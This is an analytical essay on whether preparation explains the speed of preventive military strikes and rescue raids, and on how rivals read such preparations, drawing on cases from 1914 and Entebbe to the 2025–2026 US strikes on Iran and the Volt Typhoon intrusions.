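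The hijackers' deadline of 4 July also made the Israelis more willing to take risks. A government that expects its citizens to die the next day will approve a plan it might otherwise send back for more work. A state considering a preventive strike can usually choose its date, so it has less reason to accept a plan its crews have practised for one night.

McRaven, who later led all US special operations forces, listed repetition among six principles behind successful raids, according to the publisher, Random House. Most of his eight cases succeeded, so they cannot show that rehearsal caused the success. Failed raids may have been rehearsed as much. In one of the successful raids, the troops had little time to practice. In January 1945 American Rangers freed about 500 prisoners from a Japanese camp at Cabanatuan, in the Philippines, roughly three days after their commander received the assignment.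 They had no replica of the camp, but Filipino guerrillas knew the area and scouts had watched the camp.

Earlier preparation is a weak explanation for Entebbe if any past experience counts as preparation, because every fast operation would then be well prepared and no case could contradict the claim. A fairer test is to count only work the planners would otherwise have had to do during the week. Training a hostage rescue unit counts, because doing it from scratch takes far longer than a week. Although the drawings saved time, they are more doubtful, because the planners might have managed with photographs and what the released hostages told them.

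Entebbe is therefore good evidence that long rehearsal of a particular mission is sometimes unnecessary, but poor evidence that a government can do without trained units. Israel had the drawings partly by luck, since the company had made them to build an airport. A government can train a rescue unit or a bomber squadron for years without knowing where it will go, but for most targets someone has to collect information about the buildings before the crisis, because a friendly company is unlikely to have the plans.

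## How much of a strike's speed preparation explains

Most of the quick attacks on record came after months or years of preparation. This could mean that preparation makes strikes fast, or that leaders wait until their forces are ready before giving the order. The table lists the main cases, including three in which no attack followed and several raids to rescue or capture people. Execution time is measured from the order that sent the force on its way, or from the nearest order that officials have made public.

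| Case | Advance preparation | Execution time | Did an attack follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 20 months of plans, two weeks of early movement | Untested; air strike ready six days after Kennedy saw the evidence | No |
| Son Tay, 1970 | About three months of training | Two to three days | Yes, but the camp was empty |
| Entebbe, 1976 | A standing rescue unit and a week of planning | Hours; the aircraft left before the cabinet approved | Yes |
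| Tehran hostage mission, 1980 | Over five months, with no full rehearsal | Eight days | Yes, but commanders abandoned it midway |
| Osirak, 1981 | Planning since 1978, months of training | Unclear; about 100 minutes from take-off | Yes |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | A finished strike plan | Untested; "a few days" by official estimate | No |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | No campaign plan, but a carrier nearby | About 18 days | Yes |
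| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Up to six months of study | Hours | Yes |
| Israel against Iran, 2010 | Disputed | Unknown | No |
| Israel against Iran, June 2025 | Reportedly three years of groundwork | Unknown | Yes |
| United States against Iran, June 2025 | 15 years of study and a purpose-built bomb | 25 to 31 hours | Yes |
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Months of spying and rehearsal | About two hours from the final order | Yes |
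| United States against Iran, February 2026 | Years of target work, a 44-day build-up | About nine and a half hours from the final order | Yes |

### Is preparation necessary?

Public accounts give at least a rough execution time for eight of the ten attacks. Seven of those eight took eight days or less, and planners had worked on six of the seven for about three months or longer. The exception is Entebbe, where Israel had a trained rescue unit but only a week's notice. Based on Entebbe and Afghanistan, specific preparation seems to save a capable military roughly one to four weeks, as long as the job needs no unusual weapon and no information that takes long to collect.

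The strike on Fordow needed both the GBU-57 and years of study. Without them, American bombers could have flown there just as quickly, but their bombs would probably not have reached the enrichment halls. The lack of preparation would have weakened the attack without necessarily delaying it.

A state can often attack quickly if it accepts a less effective strike. The attacks on the Osirak reactor may be an example. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets attacked the reactor and did only minor damage. Israeli pilots destroyed it the following June, after months of training for that one target. The comparison is loose, because little is public about how Iran prepared and its air force was also fighting a war.

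Comparing two strikes by speed alone is misleading unless they had a similar chance of success. For a hard target, a better measure is how soon a state could attack with, say, an 80 percent chance of destroying it. By that measure, preparing to strike Fordow saved at least months, and probably years.

In June 2025, the flight to Iran took about 18 of the 25 to 31 hours between the green light and the first bomb. More preparation could have saved at most 13 hours, unless the bombers had started from a closer base.

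### Yongbyon, 1994

The United States prepared to bomb North Korea in 1994 but did not, which suggests that preparation alone is not enough to produce a fast strike. North Korea had ejected international inspectors from its reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* cites a Washington Post article by two former Pentagon officials, William Perry and Ashton Carter, who wrote that North Korea was within a few months of extracting enough plutonium for about six bombs.

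William Perry was defense secretary when the Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. He believed the attack would work without spreading radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). The plant stood above ground, so the attack needed no special bomb. Perry called it an "impressive plan" that the military could carry out with just a few days' notice, according to The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown*.

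Perry nevertheless chose not to go ahead. He expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea with conventional weapons, and he feared that the fighting could grow into a much larger war. In the interview, he compared the strike to the first chapter of a book, which could be happy, and said he worried about the second.

Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said that no one thought the strike would stop North Korea's weapons programme. According to the Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility*, the aim was to hurt the country enough to bring it back to the negotiating table. Perry and Gallucci could both be right, since a strike can destroy a reactor without ending the programme it belongs to.

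The estimate of a few days also covered only the strike. Perry and Carter had made plans to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably follow. If President Clinton had wanted those troops in South Korea first, the strike would have had to wait weeks or months for them to arrive.

On 16 June 1994, Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea was willing to freeze its nuclear programme. That October the two governments signed a deal that gave North Korea energy assistance in return for the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002 amid evidence that North Korea was cheating, and in 2006 the country tested a nuclear bomb. In 2017 Perry still thought that avoiding military action had been right. Nobody can know whether a strike would have led to the war he feared, so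 the case doesn't show whether he was right. But having a plan ready clearly did not determine whether the United States would strike.

### Israel's readiness order of 2010

In November 2012 *Uvda*, an investigative programme on Israel's Channel 2, revealed a 2010 argument at the top of the Israeli government. After a meeting of seven senior ministers, Prime Minister Netanyahu told the military chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, to raise readiness to "P Plus", which means that a strike could be imminent, according to The Forward's *Israeli Army Resisted March to Iran War*. The Independent's *Israel stepped back from brink of war with Iran in 2010* reported that Ehud Barak, then defence minister, confirmed that he and Netanyahu had given the order.

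Ashkenazi objected to taking this step without being sure of following through, according to *Was Israel on verge of war in 2010?* (Ynetnews). He also warned that Israel's enemies would notice the alert and might respond in a way that led to war, according to *Israeli PM was ready to attack Iran nuclear program* (Maclean's). Dagan objected on legal grounds that only the full security cabinet could decide on war, and he accused the two politicians of trying to "steal" that decision, according to *Israel Ordered Iran Strike Preparations in 2010, Says New Report* (East Idaho News).

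Netanyahu and Barak backed down. Neither chief refused the order, according to Israel National News' *Meir Dagan*, so the politicians could presumably have insisted.

Barak told the programme that the order was reversible and did not make war inevitable. He blamed Ashkenazi for something else, saying that at the decisive moment the answer was that the ability to strike did not exist. People close to Ashkenazi reportedly disputed this, saying he had prepared the option but thought using it then would be a strategic mistake.

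Both sides had reputations to protect. In 2012 Barak was still in office and warning publicly about Iran, while Ashkenazi and Dagan had retired and become critics of a strike. They may also have meant different things by capability. The Forward reported that the dispute was over the capability for a *successful* strike. In 2010 Israel could have sent jets to Iran, but it had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow. A general could truthfully say both that his force was ready to fly and that it could not do what ministers wanted.

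Reporters also disagreed about how close Israel came to war. Global Issues' *Netanyahu's 2010 Order Was Not a Move to War on Iran* (2012) argued that nobody at the meeting believed Netanyahu had decided to attack. If so, he meant the order to create an option, and the chiefs objected mainly because they thought creating one was itself dangerous.

The episode is weaker evidence than Yongbyon that preparation is not enough, because Israel may not have been fully prepared. It does show that an order to get ready can itself start a political fight and so make the decision take longer.

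### The strikes that become famous

Most of the cases in the table are there because an attack took place. Plans that leaders never used tend to stay classified, and historians learn about them decades later or not at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that militaries prepare 60 operations in detail, that leaders carry out 12 of them, and that 10 of those are fast. Suppose that there are also three fast strikes by forces that had prepared little. Anyone who collects fast strikes will find that

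10 / 13 ≈ 77 percent

of them followed detailed preparation, which looks impressive. But the share of prepared operations that led to a fast strike is only

10 / 60 ≈ 17 percent.

The first figure measures how fast strikes come about. A government deciding whether to prepare needs a figure closer to the second, but nobody outside government knows how many plans go unused.

In a 1990s study for the US Air Force's Air University, Prebeck called Osirak the most publicised case of a country choosing a preventive attack. Prebeck compared it with two earlier periods when a great power considered preventive war but did not start one. The United States considered it when the Soviet Union was first building its nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union considered it during its border clashes with China in 1969.

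The United States has several times planned for military action against North Korea without attacking. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in April 1969, President Nixon's staff spent months looking for a usable military response. Wampler (2010) published declassified papers on the search, which he described as frustrating, in *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?*. In 2017 the Trump administration paid more attention to the idea of a strike on North Korea's nuclear programme, but the Singapore summit in June 2018 pushed it aside, according to the Wilson Center's *Preventing North Korea Nuclear Breakout* (2018).

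The missing cases mostly distort estimates of how often preparation leads to a strike. The execution times in the table have a different flaw, because a leader who waits until everything is ready before giving the final order will always appear to act quickly. Trump's order in February 2026, for example, came after a 44-day build-up.

Officials also have reasons to credit a quick success to preparation rather than to luck or a weak enemy. Caine's account of the long work on Fordow and the Israeli accounts of the smuggled drones both suited the governments that released them.

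The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed publicly, and the Joint Chiefs commissioned a review. As a result, the weaknesses in the mission's preparation are better documented than those of almost any successful operation. A few more such reviews, of cancelled operations as well as failed ones, would be more useful than another account of a success.

### How readiness wears off

A plan that would have worked when it was written may fail months later because the target has changed. North Vietnam moved the prisoners out of Son Tay before the raiders had begun to train, and Yongbyon would have lost most of its value as a target once North Korea had removed the plutonium. A state can detect some of these changes by continuing to monitor the target, but this costs money and takes satellites and analysts away from other work.

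The people who rehearse a plan also move on, since American officers commonly spend two or three years in a post. If a headquarters replaces its staff evenly over three years, half of those who rehearsed the plan will have left after 18 months. Their successors inherit the documents, but these don't record everything the original staff learned by practising.

Competing demands also matter, because a country that keeps ships and aircraft ready to strike one rival has fewer to use against another. The United States had 11 ships in the Caribbean until the *Gerald R. Ford* left in February 2026. It then assembled at least 16 in the Middle East, according to Toropin and Finley. The US Navy has about 11 aircraft carriers, most of which are usually in repair or training, so two in one region may be half of those available.

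The Air Force faces the same constraint with its bombers. It has 19 B-2s, and in February 2026 it was keeping the fleet at "abnormally high readiness" to deliver the GBU-57, according to a report relayed by JNS's *US military buildup and scenarios for war with Iran*. Crews must later do any maintenance they postpone during such a period, so readiness usually falls afterwards.

There is no public figure for the full cost of keeping a strike option open, and one would be hard to calculate because the Navy would have to pay its sailors wherever they were. Keeping the option open also keeps people away from home for longer. The Pentagon has extended deployments in the Middle East into 2027, partly to let Trump choose between economic pressure, limited operations and a broader escalation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon extends Middle East deployments into 2027 as Iran war continues*.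 Such extensions can't go on indefinitely, because tired crews and worn equipment eventually have to go home.

A force is easier to keep ready if it is allowed longer notice. The force for the 1980 Iran hostage rescue could act at seven days' notice while its units trained in the United States. Holding it at a few hours' notice would have meant keeping it near Iran, where someone might have seen it. For a fixed target with no deadline, a week's notice is probably enough.

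### Does a ready option pull leaders toward using it?

Because readiness wears off, a leader may feel pressure to strike while forces are ready. Ashkenazi's objection in 2010 was based on a similar worry, that an alert could lead to a war nobody had decided to fight. The best-known example of such pressure is the outbreak of the First World War, and historians have argued about it for a century.

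On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, moved to crush Serbia, and Russia, with French backing, supported Serbia. Each of these powers planned to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail. Mobilisation nearly tripled the German and Austro-Hungarian armies. Germany planned to attack through Belgium and defeat France quickly, before Russia's slower army was ready.

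The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the outbreak of the First World War "war by timetable". In his view, as summarized in RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011), military plans largely took the decision away from the politicians, and led to war once governments had ordered the complicated movement of troops by railway.

The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) offered a fuller explanation. He argued that the cause was a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage in war. If they did, an army that mobilised even a day late could lose a great deal. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Many officials also thought that a rival might mobilise in secret for a short time, which made waiting look even more dangerous.

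That belief limited the available plans, because officers prepared only the options they thought prudent. On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. Russian officers then told their civilian superiors that no plan for this existed and that improvising one would disrupt a later mobilisation against Germany. Left with full mobilisation or retreat, Russia's leaders chose full mobilisation on 30 July. Van Evera concluded that faith in the offensive gave planners "greater power to bind statesmen to the plans they had prepared".

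Some leaders may not have known what their own plans contained. The German plan required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège almost as soon as mobilisation began, which is one reason mobilisation meant war. *The Origins of the First World War, Part I* (Van Evera, 2018) lists, among rival explanations, an account in which the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned of this attack only on 31 July.

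The historian Marc Trachtenberg rejects the idea that military plans took the politicians of 1914 by surprise. He restated his case in the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). Russia began preliminary military measures on 25 and 26 July and tried to hide them, which suggests that its leaders knew the measures were dangerous. They also understood why Germany could not wait while Russia prepared, since the whole German plan relied on being faster. Trachtenberg noted that stories about military schedules driving countries into war have always appealed to people partly because they excuse the politicians.

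Trachtenberg also argued that leaders became interested in compromise only because the danger of war had become real. Germany's leaders had long assumed that Russia was bluffing. After learning on 29 July that Russia had ordered partial mobilisation, Bethmann sent Vienna a message at about three in the morning demanding that it accept a negotiated solution. Trachtenberg accepted that Russia's general mobilisation stopped a political process that might have led to an agreement, but he thought it a mistake to treat the mobilisation and the diplomacy as separate.

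Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who responded to Trachtenberg in the same forum, put more of the blame on Germany. Copeland argued that Germany wanted a continental war while it could still win one, and that the exact order of the mobilisations is therefore a distraction. If he is right, the plans did not lead Germany's leaders into a war they did not already want.

Evidence suggests that leaders could hold their plans back when they had a reason to. In the last days of the 1914 crisis, governments gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike to look like the victims of aggression, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. The French president kept his troops ten kilometres from the border, and Germany's leaders benefited at home from letting Russia mobilise first. This is strong evidence against a literal reading of "war by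 timetable".

Van Evera's version holds up better because it assumes only that leaders had few options and believed each day of waiting hurt them, not that they were helpless. The Russian decision of 30 July seems to fit it. A ready plan is probably most dangerous when it is the only plan and the other side can gain by moving first.

Leaders may also be more careful if they believe they can lose control of their military plans. Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, in which Barbara Tuchman argued that military schedules drew Europe into the First World War. The National Interest's *The Great War* called her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

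### The build-up of February 2026

A mobilisation timetable does not seem to have driven the American attack on Iran. News Ghana's *US Forces Poised to Strike Iran as Diplomacy Stumbles* (2026) reports that on 19 February 2026 officials said the forces could strike as early as that weekend, while Trump was privately arguing both for and against an attack. The attack came a week after that weekend, and intelligence about a meeting in Tehran determined the date. Trump had several options, and nobody has suggested that American generals told him a day's delay would be disastrous. Iran could not have matched the American force by mobilising faster.

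Trachtenberg's account fits more closely. Trump's government used the ships and aircraft to press Iran in negotiations. On 19 February he set a public deadline, saying, according to JNS, that "10, 15 days" would be enough time for a deal. He attacked nine days later. Gambrell (2026) reported in *Iranians worry over American military buildup as last-chance round of talks* that the Iranians were due to submit a written proposal within weeks and that another round of talks was planned for 26 February. As in 1914, the threat of force accompanied the diplomacy and then ended it, and the leaders knew the risk.

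In 1914, European governments delayed partly because they needed their people to believe that the war was defensive. This constraint was weak in the United States as it considered military action against Iran. Ravid (2026), in *Trump moves closer to a major war with Iran*, observed little public debate about what could be the country's most consequential military action in a decade.

The build-up may still have put milder pressure on Trump to strike. In January, American bombers went on high alert after he asked for ways to respond to Iran's killing of protesters, according to New York Times reporting in Newsbeast's *Πού βρίσκεται η «αρμάδα» του Τραμπ* (2026). The forces he began to gather over the protests were still available when his demands turned to nuclear weapons, and sending them home without a deal would have looked like a retreat.

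The temptation of having a force ready is hard to distinguish from an earlier decision to attack. Trump held back in January, when the force was too small, and attacked in February, when it was large. Both explanations fit, since he may have been tempted by the ready force or may have made up his mind early and waited for the ships. Evidence that he was undecided in mid-February slightly favours temptation, but it comes from anonymous officials, and eight months earlier the White House had feigned indecision to hide an attack.

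## How rivals read preparations for a strike

A foreign government can photograph tankers on a runway without learning what the leader who sent them intends. The American ships and aircraft that gathered near Iran in February 2026 could have been there to deter an Iranian attack on Israel, put pressure on Iran's negotiators or start a war. If Trump was as undecided that month as officials claimed, even a spy in the White House could not have told Tehran which purpose they served.

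How much a preparation reveals depends on how often states do the same thing for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance in any month that a country is preparing a real attack. Its bombers hold a long-range exercise before every attack, but also in 30 percent of ordinary months. A rival that sees an exercise should put the chance of an attack at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6 percent.

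Now suppose that the rival finds a full-size copy of one of its own buildings in the other country's desert. If such a copy appears before 90 percent of attacks and in only 1 percent of ordinary months, the chance becomes

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65 percent.

The second figure would fall if the copy stood there for years, since a state may build one for a plan it never uses.

An attacker can hide real preparations among routine ones. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its readiness because of an Egyptian build-up, and no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal again that autumn, supposedly for an annual exercise, Israel's chief of military intelligence still thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

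### Costly signals

A state that wants a rival to give something up has to convince it that the threat is real, and threats are easy to make. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if its cost would probably deter a state that was only bluffing. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to send such a signal. The first is to sink costs, which means spending money that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. The second is to tie hands, usually by making a public threat that the leader would be penalised at home for not carrying out. Trump did both in February 2026, when he moved two carriers and announced a deadline of 10 or 15 days.

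The sunk cost of a build-up signals determination only if a determined state would pay it and a half-hearted one would not. Suppose a determined state would gain $10 billion from its rival's retreat, a half-hearted one would gain only $3 billion, and the rival retreats whenever it sees a build-up. If the build-up costs $5 billion, only the determined state will pay for it, so the rival is right to take it seriously. If it costs $2 billion, both would pay, and the rival cannot tell them apart. This is one reason a routine exercise, which a country would pay for anyway, is a weak signal.

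In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. An intuitive reason is that a leader who makes a public threat loses nothing if the rival gives way, while money spent on mobilising is lost whatever the rival does. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do sometimes bluff and called this a puzzle for the theory.

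Sending a squadron to a forward base costs money, can embarrass the leader who later brings it home without a deal, and makes an attack easier. The last effect matters most for a preventive strike, because a government that has already decided to attack would send the squadron too. The rival may then conclude that the build-up is not a bluff without knowing whether a concession would prevent an attack.

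The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. If a gunman threatens to shoot his victim for taking another step, the victim must also believe that he won't be shot if he stops. Iran had reason to doubt such assurances in February 2026, because the United States had bombed it eight months earlier while talks were under way.

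### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and the first may end up no safer. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. RAND, an American research organisation, found that US forces stationed abroad can both deter and provoke armed conflict.

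In 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had created the Fordow enrichment plant as a backup because of threats to attack its nuclear sites, including Natanz. If that was true, preparations to stop Iran's programme led Iran to build part of it under a mountain. The United States responded by improving the GBU-57 bunker-buster bomb.

The American, British and French governments rejected Iran's explanation. They pointed out that Iran had kept the Fordow plant secret and had planned space for only about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. If they were right, Fordow was less a security dilemma than an ordinary contest, because Iran was pursuing something its rivals had good reason to fear. But a government that wants a bomb may still build inside a mountain because it expects an attack, so both explanations can be partly true.

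### What to show and what to hide

A method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may stop working the same week the enemy learns about it, while a new tank would still work. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, called weapons that depend on secrecy in this way "clandestine capabilities" and described the trade-off they create. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but showing it helps the rival defeat it. Merely announcing it may not help, since the rival can dismiss the claim as a trick.

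American tracking of Soviet missile submarines illustrates the danger of exposure. In the 1960s the US Navy followed these submarines with great success, and American leaders kept quiet about it because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. The Soviets responded after a spy ring told Moscow about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

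Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a military capability if they have, or could build, another way of doing the same job, and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. Earlier research mostly studied crises, when states have an incentive to hide their capabilities. Over decades of peacetime competition, the political benefits of showing strength can outweigh the military advantage lost.

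In the 1980s, the United States hid one capability from the Soviets and revealed another. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING could interfere with the Soviet system for commanding its forces, including nuclear ones. The Soviets could have fixed the flaws fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. This exposed a way of listening to Soviet air defences, but the United States had others, and changing the radio procedures would have been difficult for the slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

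A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, and allegedly fed them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating stealth. This is consistent with the deception having worked, but stealth was difficult to counter in any case. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also uses stealth aircraft as examples. When the Air Force unveiled the B-2 in November 1988, it kept guests in front of the aircraft so they could not see the back, but a trade magazine hired a small plane and photographed it from above.

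A state that hides a preparation completely also gives up some of the benefits of rehearsal. Green and Long noted that many participants in classified war games know nothing about the most secret weapons and have to assume they work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, added that a weapon nobody can practise with under realistic conditions may perform badly when it is needed.

### Bombs, bombers, replicas, drones and implants

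The argument works fairly well for the preparations in this report. A bomb test is among the safer ones to reveal, because a rival with a buried plant can respond only by digging deeper, which takes years. The Associated Press reported that the US Air Force posted photographs of the GBU-57 in May 2023 and then removed them, apparently because markings on the bombs revealed details of their contents. The AP also reported that month that Iran was digging tunnels near Natanz that might be beyond the bomb's reach. Iran knew enough about the weapon to start countering it, but it did not move its plant at Fordow.

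Other countries can learn from a test too. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that technology spreads when states reveal what they have. This risk is probably small for a very large bomb, because few air forces could carry one, and greater for a cheap technique.

Rivals can easily see a bomber deployment but have trouble interpreting it. In the spring of 2025 the United States sent at least six B-2s to Diego Garcia. American aircraft were bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen at the time, and Trump was threatening Iran over its nuclear programme, so the bombers were useful for both purposes. They had left by the time of the June strike on Iran, which B-2s flew from Missouri. During that operation the Air Force also sent other B-2s west over the Pacific as decoys, and journalists and amateur trackers followed them. Displaying a bomber reveals little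 about how it works, and a rival that has learned to watch for bombers may end up watching the wrong ones.

Rivals who see a replica can identify the target. In July 2015 Chinese state television broadcast an exercise in which soldiers attacked a building much like Taiwan's presidential office. China's defence ministry called the exercise routine and said it had no particular target, but Taiwan's government condemned it. A country that wanted only to train its soldiers could have used an ordinary building or kept the cameras away, so the broadcast makes sense mainly as a threat. Raiders who need surprise hide their replicas. By one popular account, the Americans training for the Son Tay raid kept their mock-up dismantled during daylight so that a Soviet satellite would not photograph it.

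Hidden drones are useful only while they stay hidden, because once the police know what to look for, they can easily search sheds and lorries. Israel's smuggled drones therefore could not deter Iran before June 2025. Israel publicised them after the attack, when it had already used many.

Malicious software inside a rival's network has the same weakness, since the network's owner may be able to delete it within days of finding it. It is also unusually ambiguous, because stealing documents and cutting off the electricity both begin with a break-in, and the owner often cannot tell which the intruder intends. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in a book of that name. Even defenders can look like attackers when they break into a rival's network only to learn what attacks the rival is planning.

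### Do exercises provoke rivals?

Governments often complain that an opponent's exercises threaten them. After meeting Kim Jong Un in 2018, Trump called American exercises with South Korea "very provocative" and "very expensive" and said he would stop them. Unlike preparations for preventive strikes, exercises are common enough to study statistically. A new multinational exercise begins every 8.9 days on average.

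In *Deterrence and Restraint*, Kuo and Blankenship (2022) found that joint exercises from 1973 to 2003 did not in general escalate conflicts, and that exercises between formal allies made escalation less likely. Their data pair each state with every possible opponent and treat each direction separately, so Russia's behaviour toward Georgia and Georgia's toward Russia are different observations. They first modelled what leads one state to start a conflict with another, then estimated how exercises affect the chance that the conflict escalates.

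Joint exercises may be more likely to lead to war when the partners have no alliance, because an alliance sets limits on what each member will do for the others. Without those limits, a country that has trained with powerful friends may think they will rescue it. In July 2008 Georgia, which was not a NATO member, took part in Sea Breeze, an exercise with 16 countries, five of them in NATO. Its president, Mikheil Saakashvili, felt that he had Western support, and in August he moved against the separatist region of South Ossetia. Russia then went to war with Georgia. By contrast, the annual REFORGER exercises that NATO held in the 1970s and 1980s never led to fighting with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

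In *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?* (1 February 2022), Blankenship applied the findings to Ukraine. He expected NATO's exercises with Ukraine to do little to deter Russia, because Ukraine was outside the alliance, but was more hopeful about exercises with members such as Estonia. Russia invaded Ukraine 23 days later and has not invaded Estonia. Both outcomes fit his argument, but the alliance may have protected Estonia even without exercises.

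Statistical studies have the same problem, because allies who train together often differ from other pairs of states in ways that also deter attack, and a model can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Findings about escalation also can't show whether a rival became frightened and quietly began building underground.

Korea offers a more direct test, because the United States and South Korea have exercised together regularly since 1976 and North Korea protests loudly. Studies disagree about whether the exercises make North Korea more hostile, but two found no such pattern. *War Games* (D'Orazio 2012) combined a new list of exercises with a database in which software sorts news reports into hostile and friendly events. It found that North Korea did not systematically become more hostile, in words or deeds, during or near the exercises. CSIS reached a similar result when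 it compared the spring exercises of 2005 to 2016 with North Korean behaviour. Relations stayed as good or bad as they had been before each exercise, despite the fiery language.

In *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* (2021), Bernhardt and Sukin argue that the exercises fail to deter North Korea and instead provoke hostile statements and actions. They take this response as evidence that North Korea sees the exercises as a serious threat to its security.

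Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. An angry broadcast and a missile launch are both responses, but only the launch brings war closer. The large exercises also happen at roughly the same times each year, and North Korea's army has its own training season, so a launch in March could be a response to the Americans or part of its own schedule. The null results count against the idea that routine exercises regularly cause a crisis, but they don't show whether North Korea is afraid, or whether an exercise that broke the routine would cause a crisis. Such an exercise would be closer to what a state preparing a strike would hold.

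### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's fictional scenario, in which a war that began in Yemen spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO held similar exercises every year, and some accounts describe this one as too routine to alarm anyone.

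But at least four elements were new, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University that obtains declassified documents. They included new procedures for releasing the weapons and a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. The timing was also bad, because the Soviets had shot down the Korean airliner two months earlier and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

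In 1984 the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real risk of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret material, disagreed. Its 109-page review, dated 15 February 1990 and described in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) published the review after a 12-year effort to have it declassified, and considered it proof that the 1983 war scare was real.

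The board gave weight to the fact that Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought he had made the right choice, though he did not know how worried the Soviets might be. Raising the American alert would have looked to the Soviets like the next step in a real attack.

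Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argued the opposite, that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to spot signs of a surprise nuclear attack, supposedly fed the panic, but by Miles's account it was far from operational in 1983. Another historian, Vojtech Mastny, had expressed doubts in 2009. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, began his review of Miles's article with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

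The two sides of the debate disagree partly because one is describing air commanders and the other the Soviet leadership. Air commanders can put aircraft on alert as a precaution, because doing so takes little effort and they would be blamed if an attack came. They could have done this even if the Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was coming and never considered striking first. There is fairly good evidence for the alert but only weak evidence that the leaders came close to war. Even a precautionary alert is worrying, because neither rival knew at the time how the other was interpreting its actions.

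### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into infrastructure networks in the United States and on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. Microsoft calls the group Volt Typhoon. The hackers mostly used tools already on the computers they entered, which made them hard to tell apart from ordinary administrators, and they routed their traffic through home and small office routers.

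In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had entered networks in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because the targets made little sense for spying. A water utility, for example, has few secrets worth stealing. In some cases the hackers had also looked for a way from the office computers to those that control machinery.

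That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the agencies did not report finding destructive software ready to be triggered. The United States also has little right to be shocked if the reporting on Nitro Zeus, its plan for a war with Iran, is accurate.

China publicly denied involvement. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed in 2024 that the culprits were criminals and that American agencies had invented the state connection to win funding. In April 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had seemed to tell an American delegation that the intrusions resulted from American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. The newspaper's account relied on people familiar with the meeting.

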